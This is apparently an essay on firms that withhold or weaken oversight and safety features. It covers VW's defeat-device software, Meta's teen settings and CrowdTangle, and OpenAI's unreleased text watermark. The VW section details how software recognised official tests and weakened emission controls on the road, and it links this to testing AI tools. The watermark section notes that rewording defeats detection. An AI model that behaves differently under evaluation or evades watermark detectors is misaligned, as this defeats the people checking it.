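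Few companies have done the same. *Transition dynamics of electricity asset-owning firms* (2024), a study of who owns the world's power plants, found that fossil-focused companies had added a meaningful amount of renewable capacity, but that only a small minority had transformed their portfolios.

Ørsted had unusual advantages. In 2006 it merged with Danish electricity companies that already knew how to build offshore wind farms. The Danish state owned most of it, and governments guaranteed the price of much of its wind power. It also had less oil to give up, since its fields sold for about $1 billion plus possible later payments. But it faced more direct cannibalisation than BP would have, because its wind farms and coal plants sold electricity to the same grid. Ørsted's example suggests that cannibalisation need not stop a company from investing in renewables if it has the skills, a patient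 owner and a guaranteed price.

Ørsted's later difficulties make the oil companies' caution look more reasonable. In 2023, as interest rates and the cost of parts rose, Ørsted cancelled two large wind farms off New Jersey and wrote off about $4 billion. In August 2025 the Trump administration ordered it to stop work on Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. A court let work resume a month later, but by then Ørsted had asked its shareholders for another $9 billion or so. It also announced plans to cut about 2,000 jobs, and its shares had lost more than 80 percent of their value since early 2021. BP and Equinor faced the same rising costs on wind farms they planned off New York, and in 2023 they wrote off a combined $840 million.

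## Volkswagen's diesel emission controls

For about seven years, Volkswagen (VW) sold diesel cars in the United States that controlled their pollution well during official tests but badly on the road. The evidence is more direct than it is for the oil companies, whose motives outsiders have to guess from budgets and lobbying. It includes measurements of the cars and VW's admission that its software weakened the controls.

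VW's pollution controls made its cars more expensive to build and less convenient to own, and they mostly benefited people other than the buyer. Drivers could not tell how well the controls were working, so VW had a reason to prefer controls that satisfied the regulator and did as little as possible the rest of the time. Unlike Kodak with film, VW was not protecting an older product.

### What the controls do and what they cost

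Diesel engines burn fuel at high temperatures with plenty of air, and some of the nitrogen and oxygen in that air combines into nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Carmakers can feed some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the temperature so that less NOx forms. They can also remove NOx from the exhaust. A lean NOx trap stores the gas until the engine burns extra fuel to clear it. A urea system sprays urea and water, often sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust, where it helps turn NOx into nitrogen and water.

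These methods use fuel or fluid and can wear out parts. In slides for a talk, Thiruvengadam (2019) described the manufacturer's task as a balance between meeting the emission limits, keeping the engine cheap to build and run, and avoiding warranty claims.

The US Justice Department's *Second Superseding Indictment*, which charged six VW managers, describes this trade-off in the larger engines made by VW's subsidiary Audi. Injecting enough AdBlue on the road would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have left less room in the boot. Prosecutors alleged that Audi's engineers therefore programmed the cars to inject less outside tests.

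VW began designing its smaller engine in 2006, when stricter American emission limits were about to take effect. James Liang, one of the engineers, admitted in a plea agreement reproduced on the website Derechos that the team soon realised the engine could not meet both the limits and customers' expectations. They turned to software that recognised the official test, a published sequence of speeds that a technician drives with the car's wheels on rollers. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and switched to a weaker mode on the road.

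In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars. According to the indictment, VW's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. If they were right, VW could not have fixed the cars just by deleting the software, because it had not built them to run the emission controls fully for years. California's air regulator, CARB, rejected VW's recall plan for the smaller engines in January 2016.

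### A study that cost $69,387

European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit for NOx. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to use cars built for the stricter American rules to show European lawmakers that much lower emissions were feasible, and was not looking for fraud. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the ICCT asked for proposals in November 2012. Their team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received about $69,387.

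The team had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida but went to southern California to find suitable cars. There it could also use CARB's laboratory, which tests cars for certification. In spring 2013 it tested a VW Jetta, a VW Passat and a BMW, using portable on-board instruments to analyse the exhaust. The five test routes covered a Los Angeles motorway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road, although the team drove only the Passat on all five. It also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres to Seattle and back.

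*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results without naming the carmakers. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Exhaust treatment | Official test in the laboratory | On the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VW Jetta | Lean NOx trap | About 50 percent below the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
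| VW Passat | Urea | About 64 percent below the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | Urea | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except on the mountain road (about 10 times) |

On its worst route the Jetta emitted about 1.5 grams per kilometre, roughly 70 times as much as in the laboratory. Hills and traffic make road driving harder on the controls, but the VWs had the advantage of starting every road test with a warm engine. The laboratory test includes a cold start, when the catalyst is not yet working.

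Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving fluid so that drivers could go longer between refills. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, but prosecutors later alleged something close to the second explanation about Audi's engines.

The BMW's results show that a diesel car could keep its emissions low in most kinds of driving, but not that VW could have achieved this in a Jetta at the same price. The BMW weighed about 800 kilograms more, had an engine 50% larger, and got 27 miles per gallon on the motorway, compared with the Jetta's 45. VW probably faced a hard engineering problem. But it could have charged more, accepted a smaller boot or stayed out of the American diesel market, and it was unwilling to do any of these.

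### The admission and the penalties

The researchers presented their results in March 2014. CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then retested the cars and asked VW increasingly specific questions. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, VW employees replied for more than 18 months with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults.

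In 2014, VW also improved the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test, partly by checking the angle of the steering wheel. VW installed the new version in existing cars through updates and told regulators and customers that the updates would improve durability and emissions.

On 3 September 2015 VW's engineers admitted to CARB that the cars contained a "defeat device", the legal term for a component or program that undermines emission controls. The EPA and CARB made the case public on 18 September. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that all three generations of the smaller engine had a second setting meant to run only during certification tests. Even the 2015 cars, which had a better urea system, had it. About 11 million cars worldwide reportedly had the software, according to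 the Congressional Research Service (2016).

VW pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion. These total $20 billion, or about $34,000 for each of the roughly 590,000 cars it had sold in the United States. By July 2026 the worldwide cost in fines and compensation had passed €32 billion, according to Digi.no's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

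If the software was worth, say, $1,000 a car to VW, a penalty of $34,000 a car would make cheating lose money on average unless the chance of discovery was below about 3 percent. VW's managers may have thought it was that low, since no American rule required anyone to test passenger cars on the road. They may also have expected a much smaller penalty. Carder and colleagues note that VW settled a defeat-device case over four models for $120,000 in 1974.

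German courts took much longer to try the managers. In May 2025, after a four-year trial, a court in Braunschweig convicted four of them. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden received two years and seven months (Bloomberg Law, *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal*, 2025). The other two received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months (Euronews, 2025).

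### Cheating and designing to the test

Other companies' diesel cars, like VW's, polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European measurements that prompted the ICCT's study included other makers, and a large gap can arise even if a car has no software that recognises a test. For example, the main American test takes place at between 20 and 30°C. A carmaker could set its emission controls to work well in that range and less well in colder weather, when recirculated exhaust is more likely to leave deposits in the engine. The car would pass the test but pollute more through much of the winter.

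The temperature setting is a case of designing to the test. Air temperature affects the engine, so a setting that depends on it could have an honest purpose, a dishonest one or both. The maker may have chosen the range with the test in mind, and the result may be bad for the air, but on a warm day the car's exhaust is as clean on the road as in the test. VW's software instead made the controls depend on whether the car was being tested. The clearest evidence is that it used the angle of the steering wheel, which has no useful connection with how much NOx an engine should emit but can help identify a test, because a car on rollers hardly needs steering.

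American law deals with the ambiguous cases by requiring carmakers to describe and justify every device that adjusts the emission controls. If a device makes the controls less effective in normal driving, the maker generally needs to show that the official test substantially covers those conditions, or that the engine needs the device for starting or for protection against damage or accidents. VW did not disclose its software, so it broke the disclosure rule as well as cheating on the test.

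In Britain, claimants and carmakers dispute what counts as a "defeat device". About 1.6 million people have sued carmakers over diesel emissions, and the first main trial examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën. The claimants alleged about 40 types of defeat device, according to the barristers' chambers One Essex Court. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the emissions test's limits outside the test.

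In July 2026 the judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the allegations. According to the official summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test and operate in order to make the controls more effective during it. Showing that the controls were weaker on the road was not enough. She cleared Ford, Nissan and Renault on every alleged device, but ruled against a coolant-temperature device in some Mercedes cars, which the company had removed in December 2015, and a fuel-injection setting in some older Peugeot-Citroën cars. She found that the Mercedes device had not made the emission controls less effective, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026).

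The ruling does not show that the other cars were clean. The claimants' lawyers, Leigh Day (2026), point out that Cockerill declined to follow several decisions of the European Union's top court. The High Court acknowledges in its summary that under a different reading of the law it would have found more defeat devices, including some in cars from each of the five makers, although most of the allegations would still have failed. Whether some of these makers broke the rules therefore depends partly on how the court defines a defeat device.

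In October 2026 Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they have to ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026)). The court scheduled a further trial for the same month to decide the consequences of the breaches it did find. Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing* reports Mercedes's argument that drivers suffered no loss.

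### Why outsiders could find it

The West Virginia team had several advantages that someone testing an AI tool may lack. It measured a gas in grams per kilometre, and the law set a limit in comparable units. It did not need VW's permission, because it could rent the Jetta and get the Passat from a private owner. Portable instruments were already available, and American rules required on-road testing of heavy vehicles. An instrument error of 10 or 20 percent also hardly matters when a car emits 15 times the limit.

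The laboratory tests were as important as the road tests. Road tests alone would have shown that two cars had high emissions, which might have meant that they were faulty or that VW was bad at building diesels. The laboratory tests showed that the same cars could easily pass the official test. The team got these results partly by luck, because it had not originally planned to work in California.

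Even so, the measurements could not show the cause, so regulators needed an explanation from VW. They could press hard for one because a carmaker cannot sell a new model year's cars without a certificate. The British claimants had the harder task of proving the purpose of particular settings, and the High Court found that none of the methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory.

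VW's software worked because the test was fixed and public. A week after the scandal broke, the EPA said it would start screening cars for defeat devices, according to its timeline of the case. VW's settlement also requires it to test its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment used to catch it. Carder and colleagues suggested that regulators use surprise driving cycles or periodically change the official ones. Either change would make tests harder to recognise, but a carmaker could still let the controls weaken in weather or traffic that no test includes.

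## Meta's teen safety settings and research access tools

Hardly any teenagers turned on some of the safety settings that Meta built for them on Instagram. Meta, which also owns Facebook, earns its money from advertising, so it earns more when people spend longer on its apps. A setting that persuades teenagers to stop scrolling is therefore a substitute for its main product. Meta also owned CrowdTangle, a tool that let journalists see which posts were spreading on Facebook. CrowdTangle embarrassed the company, though it did not reduce usage.

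### What the plaintiffs alleged

In court filings made public in November 2025, US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies alleged that Meta had intentionally designed its youth safety features to be ineffective and rarely used, and had blocked tests of features it feared might harm growth (RNZ, 2025). Meta replied that the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms* (2025). It pointed to its Teen Accounts, which have automatically put users under 18 into stricter settings since 2024.

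One of the more specific allegations concerns private accounts, which strangers cannot follow without permission. According to *Time* magazine's account of the filing, Meta's growth team estimated in 2020 that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year if it made teenagers' accounts private by default. Instagram started making new accounts private by default for under-16s in 2021, though many teenagers remained exposed. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) therefore overstates the delay when it says that Meta began rolling out privacy by default only in 2024, seven years after it had identified dangers to minors. Tech Oversight also cites a 2022 internal audit that allegedly found Instagram had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenage users in a single day.

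The plaintiffs also accused Meta of burying research. In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", which tested what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, these people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The plaintiffs say Meta then shut the project down. A Meta spokesman said it did so because the method was flawed.

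That objection has some basis, since people know whether they have stopped using Facebook and may report the improvement they expect. Meta also took part in a larger academic experiment that year, which found that leaving Facebook for six weeks slightly improved people's emotional state. Meta's researchers helped publish that result in 2025, so the company did not suppress all such findings.

### How a working feature can reach almost nobody

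The best evidence about the settings themselves came out in August 2026, when Meta went on trial against four states in Oakland, California. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, internal documents shown to the jury put adoption at 1.8 percent for Take a Break, a 2021 feature that reminds users to stop scrolling, and 8.7 percent for Quiet Mode, a 2023 feature that silences notifications late at night.

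Meta had given the public a very different impression. In December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress, Instagram head Adam Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. He admitted at the trial that Meta had not disclosed how few teenagers set them.

Both figures can be true, because a teenager has to find an optional setting, turn it on and leave it on. Suppose one teenager in five comes across the setting, one in ten of those turns it on, and nine in ten of those keep it. Then the share who have it is

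0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 percent.

If the setting were on by default and one in ten users turned it off, the share using it would be 90 percent, though the software could be the same in both cases.

The default also determines how much usage the company loses to the feature. Suppose a reminder reduces the time its users spend on Instagram by 5 percent. If 1.8 percent of teenagers have it, teenagers' total time falls by 0.09 percent, compared with 4.5 percent, or fifty times as much, if 90 percent have it. The real difference would probably be smaller, because teenagers who choose a reminder are more likely to follow it than those who get it by default. Still, a company that wants to advertise a safety feature without losing much usage can leave it off by default.

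According to trial testimony, Meta's managers considered this trade-off. George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, told the jury that his team had wanted Take a Break to be on automatically for younger teenagers but did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's products (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). He said managers also refused to turn Quiet Mode on by default, although it was hard to find in the app. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that Meta knew fewer people would use the tools if they were off by default.

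Volichenko also said he had been told that his team existed mainly to protect the company in lawsuits. That is second-hand, but it fits a document the jury saw. A passage in it about how Meta responds to regulators included the sentence "Sometimes we comply in the most minimal or literal way possible." Fogu said he did not remember whether he had written it. The sentence suggests that someone at Meta regarded compliance versions as a normal option, but it does not show that Take a Break was one.

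Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, went further and testified that Take a Break was "designed to fail". He had stopped working for Meta before the feature launched, so his claim was an expert's opinion rather than an account of what managers had decided.

Mosseri replied that usage had been disappointingly low but had since improved a great deal, because Meta turned the features on by default when it launched Teen Accounts. This helps Meta defend its present products but makes the earlier ones harder to defend. Changing a default is not hard to engineer, so the most likely explanation for the years of delay is that Meta was unwilling to do it. Managers may also have worried that unrequested reminders would annoy people, but the reason Volichenko recalled was the effect on usage. The evidence supports the charge that Meta knowingly left the features off and hard to find,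 but it does not show that anyone at Meta designed them to malfunction.

High adoption doesn't prove that a feature works. A teenager can dismiss a reminder in a second, so when reminders are on by default, the useful figure is how much they reduce teenagers' time on the app.

### Testing the settings from outside

Outsiders can check many of these settings without internal documents. In March 2025 Béjar set up test accounts and tried 47 of the 53 teen safety tools that Meta listed for Instagram. The accounts imitated a teenager, a parent and a malicious adult, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with Béjar to verify the results in June and July. The results appeared that September in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts,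 Broken Promises* (2025), which Béjar produced with academics and child-safety groups.

They rated each tool red, yellow or green. Red meant that the tool no longer existed or was substantially ineffective, yellow that it reduced harm but had limitations, and green that it worked as Meta described. Fairplay reports that 64 percent of the 47 tools were ineffective and 17 percent worked as described, which comes to 30 red, 9 yellow and 8 green.

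Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts, according to TribLive. It also said that teenagers in Teen Accounts saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Those outcomes matter more than the number of working tools, but only Meta has the data to check them.

The count also weights all tools equally, so a missing tool that few people would have used counts as much as a broken barrier between children and predatory adults. Béjar and the campaigners were already critics of Meta, but they published their scoring rules, so others can repeat the tests. More importantly, a red rating doesn't show why a tool failed. Filtering harmful content is hard because people keep finding new words for it, whereas a tool usually disappears because someone decided to remove it.

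A later study, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, covered four platforms. The researchers tested whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, so a working feature failed if it was buried in the settings. Of the 86 features they tested, 51 failed, or 59 percent, according to the Social Science Research Council. On Snapchat, for example, adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction. Meta therefore does not seem unusual. This could mean the problem is hard, but the other platforms also compete for teenagers' time and have much the same incentive.

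### Verdicts, appeals and a settlement

American courts have mostly considered whether Meta's platforms harmed young people and whether the company misled the public, rather than why a particular setting was weak.

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $6 million, of which YouTube owed $1.8 million, according to ABC7's *Teen safety updates coming to Facebook, Instagram, Messenger* (2026). Meta responded that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". It appealed in July 2026, disputing the jury's conclusion that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

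In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer-protection law 75,000 times. At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $375 million. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial without a jury, and in August he ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance and "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers, according to Tech Policy Press. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) reported in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order applies only in New Mexico and set no deadline for the new features, and that Meta said it would appeal. Biedscheid declined to order any change to Meta's algorithms, according to *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026).

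In May, Meta settled with a Kentucky school district whose case was due to be the first of its kind to go to trial (Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026)). On 26 August, eight days into the Oakland trial, it settled with the attorneys general of most US states, so the jury never decided what to make of Volichenko's testimony. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Claims by individuals and other school districts continue, according to PPC Land (2026).

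The settlement sets unusually detailed rules for default settings and for how easily teenagers can find optional ones. Teenagers are limited to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. The two-hour limit does not count messaging or videos of at least 22 minutes. Meta must hide the number of likes by default. It must also put optional settings, such as turning off autoplay, within three taps or swipes and make them visible without scrolling. When it offers teenagers a feed without personalised recommendations, it may not preselect either answer.

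By late December 2026, Meta must interrupt teenagers with prompts after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and show a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. It must also give an independent auditor data on how well the prompts work. This data is a better test than adoption because it lets the auditor see whether teenagers stop scrolling. The time limit and night block are due by late February 2027.

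These defaults protect only the teenagers whom Meta identifies as teenagers, so the settlement also limits how often its age checks may mistake teenagers for adults. If Meta uses an outside company's method, the error rate within a year must be no more than 3 percent for 13- to 15-year-olds and 10 percent for 16- and 17-year-olds. Meta's own methods may start at 7 and 14 percent. An independent tester has to check them every year, so Meta cannot meet the requirement with an age check that identifies few teenagers.

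The financial penalty is small compared with Meta's revenue. PPC Land added up the payments in the settlement documents and got at most $17.2 billion over ten years, while Meta puts the total at about $18 billion. PPC Land's total averages about $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1 percent of Meta's annual advertising revenue. That revenue was $59.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Katharina Kopp argued in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (Center for Digital Democracy, 2026) that Meta would still profit from holding young people's attention. That gives Meta a reason to prefer weak versions of whatever the settlement leaves to its discretion.

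Meta's argument for its earlier caution is that when teenagers are restricted on one app, "they simply move to another" (Meta, 2026). If a time limit cuts a teenager's Instagram use by ten hours a month and the teenager spends six of those hours on TikTok instead, Meta loses all ten hours but the teenager's total falls by only four. A rule that covered every platform would help the teenager more, and Meta would lose fewer users. In line with this reasoning, the settlement cuts the limit to one hour per app if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms.

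If Meta believes this, it had a reason to ask for a common rule long before the trial. About $5 billion of the payments also depends on its rivals accepting the terms and similar financial obligations. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, although it would then owe more. It may want the same limits for everyone badly enough to pay for them, or it may expect its rivals to refuse.

The new protections apply in the participating US states and territories. Whether Meta offers them elsewhere will show if they are a compliance version.

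### CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle began as a start-up that helped publishers track how their posts performed on social media. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free for newsrooms. It was then a complement to Facebook, because it encouraged publishers to post more. Journalists and researchers later began using it as an oversight tool. They could watch public posts gather likes, comments and shares in near real time, and see which pages had spread a false story.

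In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, began using CrowdTangle to publish a daily list of the ten link posts from American Facebook pages that had received the most interactions. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino often dominated it. Facebook's executives objected that the list measured interactions, not how many people had seen a post. They had a point, because a post that 1,000 people see and 100 comment on would rank above one that 100,000 people see and 50 comment on.

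Facebook could have answered the criticism by adding the number of views to CrowdTangle. In July 2021 Roose reported that executives had argued over how much to reveal. Some wanted to publish more data, while others complained that journalists were using the company's own tool to tell the wrong story. Brian Boland, a vice president who had argued for more openness, had already left. The company had broken up the CrowdTangle team earlier that year. Brandon Silverman, CrowdTangle's co-founder, left a few months after the article.

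Facebook then started publishing a quarterly report on the most viewed posts. *The New York Times* soon revealed that Facebook had prepared an earlier edition and held it back. The most viewed link in that edition was a news article about a doctor who had died after receiving a coronavirus vaccine, and executives worried that the report would make the company look bad. Facebook published it after the story came out, and a spokesman said the company had wanted to make some fixes first. This episode is better evidence of unwillingness than the argument over Roose's lists, because the withheld report contained the data on views that Facebook had said critics should use.

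Meta stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users in early 2022 and let the tool decline. In March 2024 it announced it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Researchers and campaigners, led by the Mozilla Foundation, asked Meta to wait until after the election, but it refused. Meta said that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and that a new tool, the Meta Content Library, was more comprehensive and would help it comply with European law.

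### What replaced it

Meta's description of the data is fair, but the new library is harder to get into and to use.

| | CrowdTangle | Meta Content Library at CrowdTangle's closure |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Newsrooms, fact-checkers and many researchers | Mainly academic and non-profit researchers, after an outside academic body had approved their application |
| Number of views | Only for videos | For posts in general |
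| Text of comments | Not included | Included |
| Taking data away | Users could download search results | Users could download only some posts and had to analyse the rest in a secure online environment |
| Live displays for the public | Users could create and share them | Not available |

Privacy is a plausible reason for some of these limits. In 2018 Facebook faced a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on tens of millions of users through an academic's app. The library also includes comments by ordinary people, which are more sensitive than posts by a newspaper or a politician. But privacy doesn't explain why commercial newsrooms lost access to the public posts of large pages, which they could see in CrowdTangle.

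Meta had the skill to build a good research tool, since the library contains data that CrowdTangle never had. No published document shows that Meta chose the access rules to keep journalists out. The result resembles a damaged good, because the users who had embarrassed Meta the most lost the most. But Meta may simply have built what the law required, for the researchers the law mentioned, because it no longer wanted to pay for anything else.

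The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to publicly available data. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta, partly because it was closing CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement shortly before the European elections. Within weeks Meta added public live displays to CrowdTangle, one for each of the 27 member states. Meta had evidently been able to provide these displays all along, and it shut them down with the rest of CrowdTangle in August.

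In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had broken the rules on researcher access. It said their procedures and tools might be so burdensome that researchers got partial or unreliable data. Meta disagreed and said it had changed its data access tools to comply with the law. The finding is not final, and Meta can respond to it. A final decision against Meta could bring a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

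The American settlement also sets up an independent research foundation and requires Meta to share consenting users' data with it. The data could show what individual teenagers see and how long they spend on it, which CrowdTangle never could. But teenagers who consent may differ from those who don't, and the foundation will depend on Meta to supply complete records.

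## Watermarks for AI-written text

OpenAI had a working watermark for ChatGPT's text by 2023 but did not start using one until European law required AI companies to mark what their models write. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets someone with the right detector check whether a particular company's model probably wrote a passage. The detector is therefore an oversight tool, as CrowdTangle was, but unlike CrowdTangle it could drive away customers who do not want anyone to know they used AI.

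### How the pattern gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each candidate is and picks one at random. In *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. With a watermark, the number is calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads the same, but anyone who has the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the word choices match them.

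Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked at OpenAI, proposed one way of doing this in 2022. *TextSeal2*, by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta (2026), sets out the formula. The key gives each candidate word *v* a number *R* between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the highest value of *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that it would normally choose *v*. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and the number 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and the number 0.7. The formula gives 0.32 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the model writes "grey". Across all possible keys, the model would still choose "overcast" 60 percent of the time, so on average the watermark doesn't change either word's probability.

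The detector gives each word in a passage a score of −ln(1 − *R*). In text written without the key, the scores average 1. In watermarked text the average is higher, because the chosen words tend to have a high *R*. The average is 1.5 where the model had two equally likely words to choose from. Where only one word can sensibly come next, as after "Principia" in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the key can't affect the choice and the average stays at 1. This happens more often in computer code and mathematics than in essays, so their watermark is weaker.

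*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a simpler method that shows why watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. Before each step, the method chooses a random set of "green" tokens and makes the model slightly more likely to use them. Suppose half of all tokens are green, and the watermark raises their share in the model's text to 60 percent. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, and 117 or more only about 1 percent of the time. A detector that flags passages with at least 117 would catch about 69 percent of the watermarked ones. With 400 tokens and the same 1 percent rate of false alarms, it would catch about 95 percent.

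### The classifier and the unreleased watermark

OpenAI first offered the public a classifier that looked for signs of machine writing in ordinary text and did not need a watermark. OpenAI withdrew it in 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026).

Companies with no chatbot to protect later built much better detectors than OpenAI's, though they had about two more years to work on the problem. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on a large collection of human and AI text. Most of the commercial ones performed well, and one, Pangram, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. The comparison raises the question of why OpenAI did not try again. It doesn't suggest that OpenAI built a bad classifier on purpose, since the company would have gained little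 from releasing a tool that embarrassed it.

In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had a text watermark that was described in internal documents as 99.9 percent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* says that the tool had been ready for about a year and that the company was divided over whether to release it.

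The documents also described two surveys from April 2023, according to the *Journal* article quoted in Willison (2024), *There’s a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*. People around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But 69 percent of ChatGPT users thought it would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. People often exaggerate how they would react to a change they dislike, and "less" might mean only a little less. Still, the answers gave OpenAI reason to worry that watermarks could hurt its business.

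OpenAI gave other reasons, and did not mention losing users, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It said that someone could easily defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and that watermarking might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Even a low false-positive rate would produce many false positives across a large volume of text. OpenAI also said it was giving priority to images and audio because they were widely considered riskier.

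False positives are a strong objection to watermarks. A detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand human-written essays would flag 10,000 if schools checked ten million. It matters less that watermarks are easy to remove, because a detector can be useful even if it catches only people who paste in an answer unchanged.

Classifiers are known to wrongly flag some second-language writers, because a limited vocabulary can look predictable. As Nemecek and colleagues point out, a watermark detector checks for the key, not a style of writing, so that finding doesn't carry over directly. OpenAI's concern about these writers seems to have been that a correct result would get them into trouble for legitimate use of AI. That could happen, but the risk is also a reason to tell teachers what a result means.

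### How a rival can make marking less attractive

In Arrow's model, if an incumbent passes up a worthwhile new product, an entrant can supply it. But a rival can't watermark ChatGPT's text and can only offer a similar chatbot without a watermark.

Suppose two companies each earn 100 when neither watermarks its text. If only one does, users who account for 30 percent of its earnings cut their use by half, so it loses 15, of which 10 goes to its rival. If both do, users gain nothing by switching, and each company loses only 3, from people who stop using AI for some tasks. The table gives the first company's earnings, then its rival's.

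| | Rival does not mark | Rival marks |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not mark | 100, 100 | 110, 85 |
| Company marks | 85, 110 | 97, 97 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns more by leaving its text unmarked. Without a rival, marking would cost the company about 3, and competition makes that cost five times as high. In the disk-drive industry, by contrast, competition shortened incumbents' delay.

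Now suppose marking also brings each company 5 in new business from schools and publishers. If both mark their text, each earns 102, compared with 100 if neither does. But either could raise its earnings to 110 by dropping its own watermark while the other keeps marking. The companies would have a reason to want a law that binds them both, even though neither would mark its text on its own.

The figures are invented, but Willison made much the same argument in 2024. He added that a watermark on one company's text does little good when a determined cheat can use another company's model. A rival therefore makes watermarking more costly for the company and less useful to everyone else. This argument was probably weaker in early 2023, when ChatGPT had fewer close competitors and a watermark would have covered more of the AI text in circulation.

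Independent detectors such as Pangram should give students less reason to switch to a chatbot that doesn't watermark its text. Switching gains them little if the school's software can also recognise that chatbot's writing. Outside firms can therefore supply a close substitute for a watermark detector, though without the watermark key they have to keep up with changes in how models write.

### What European law changed

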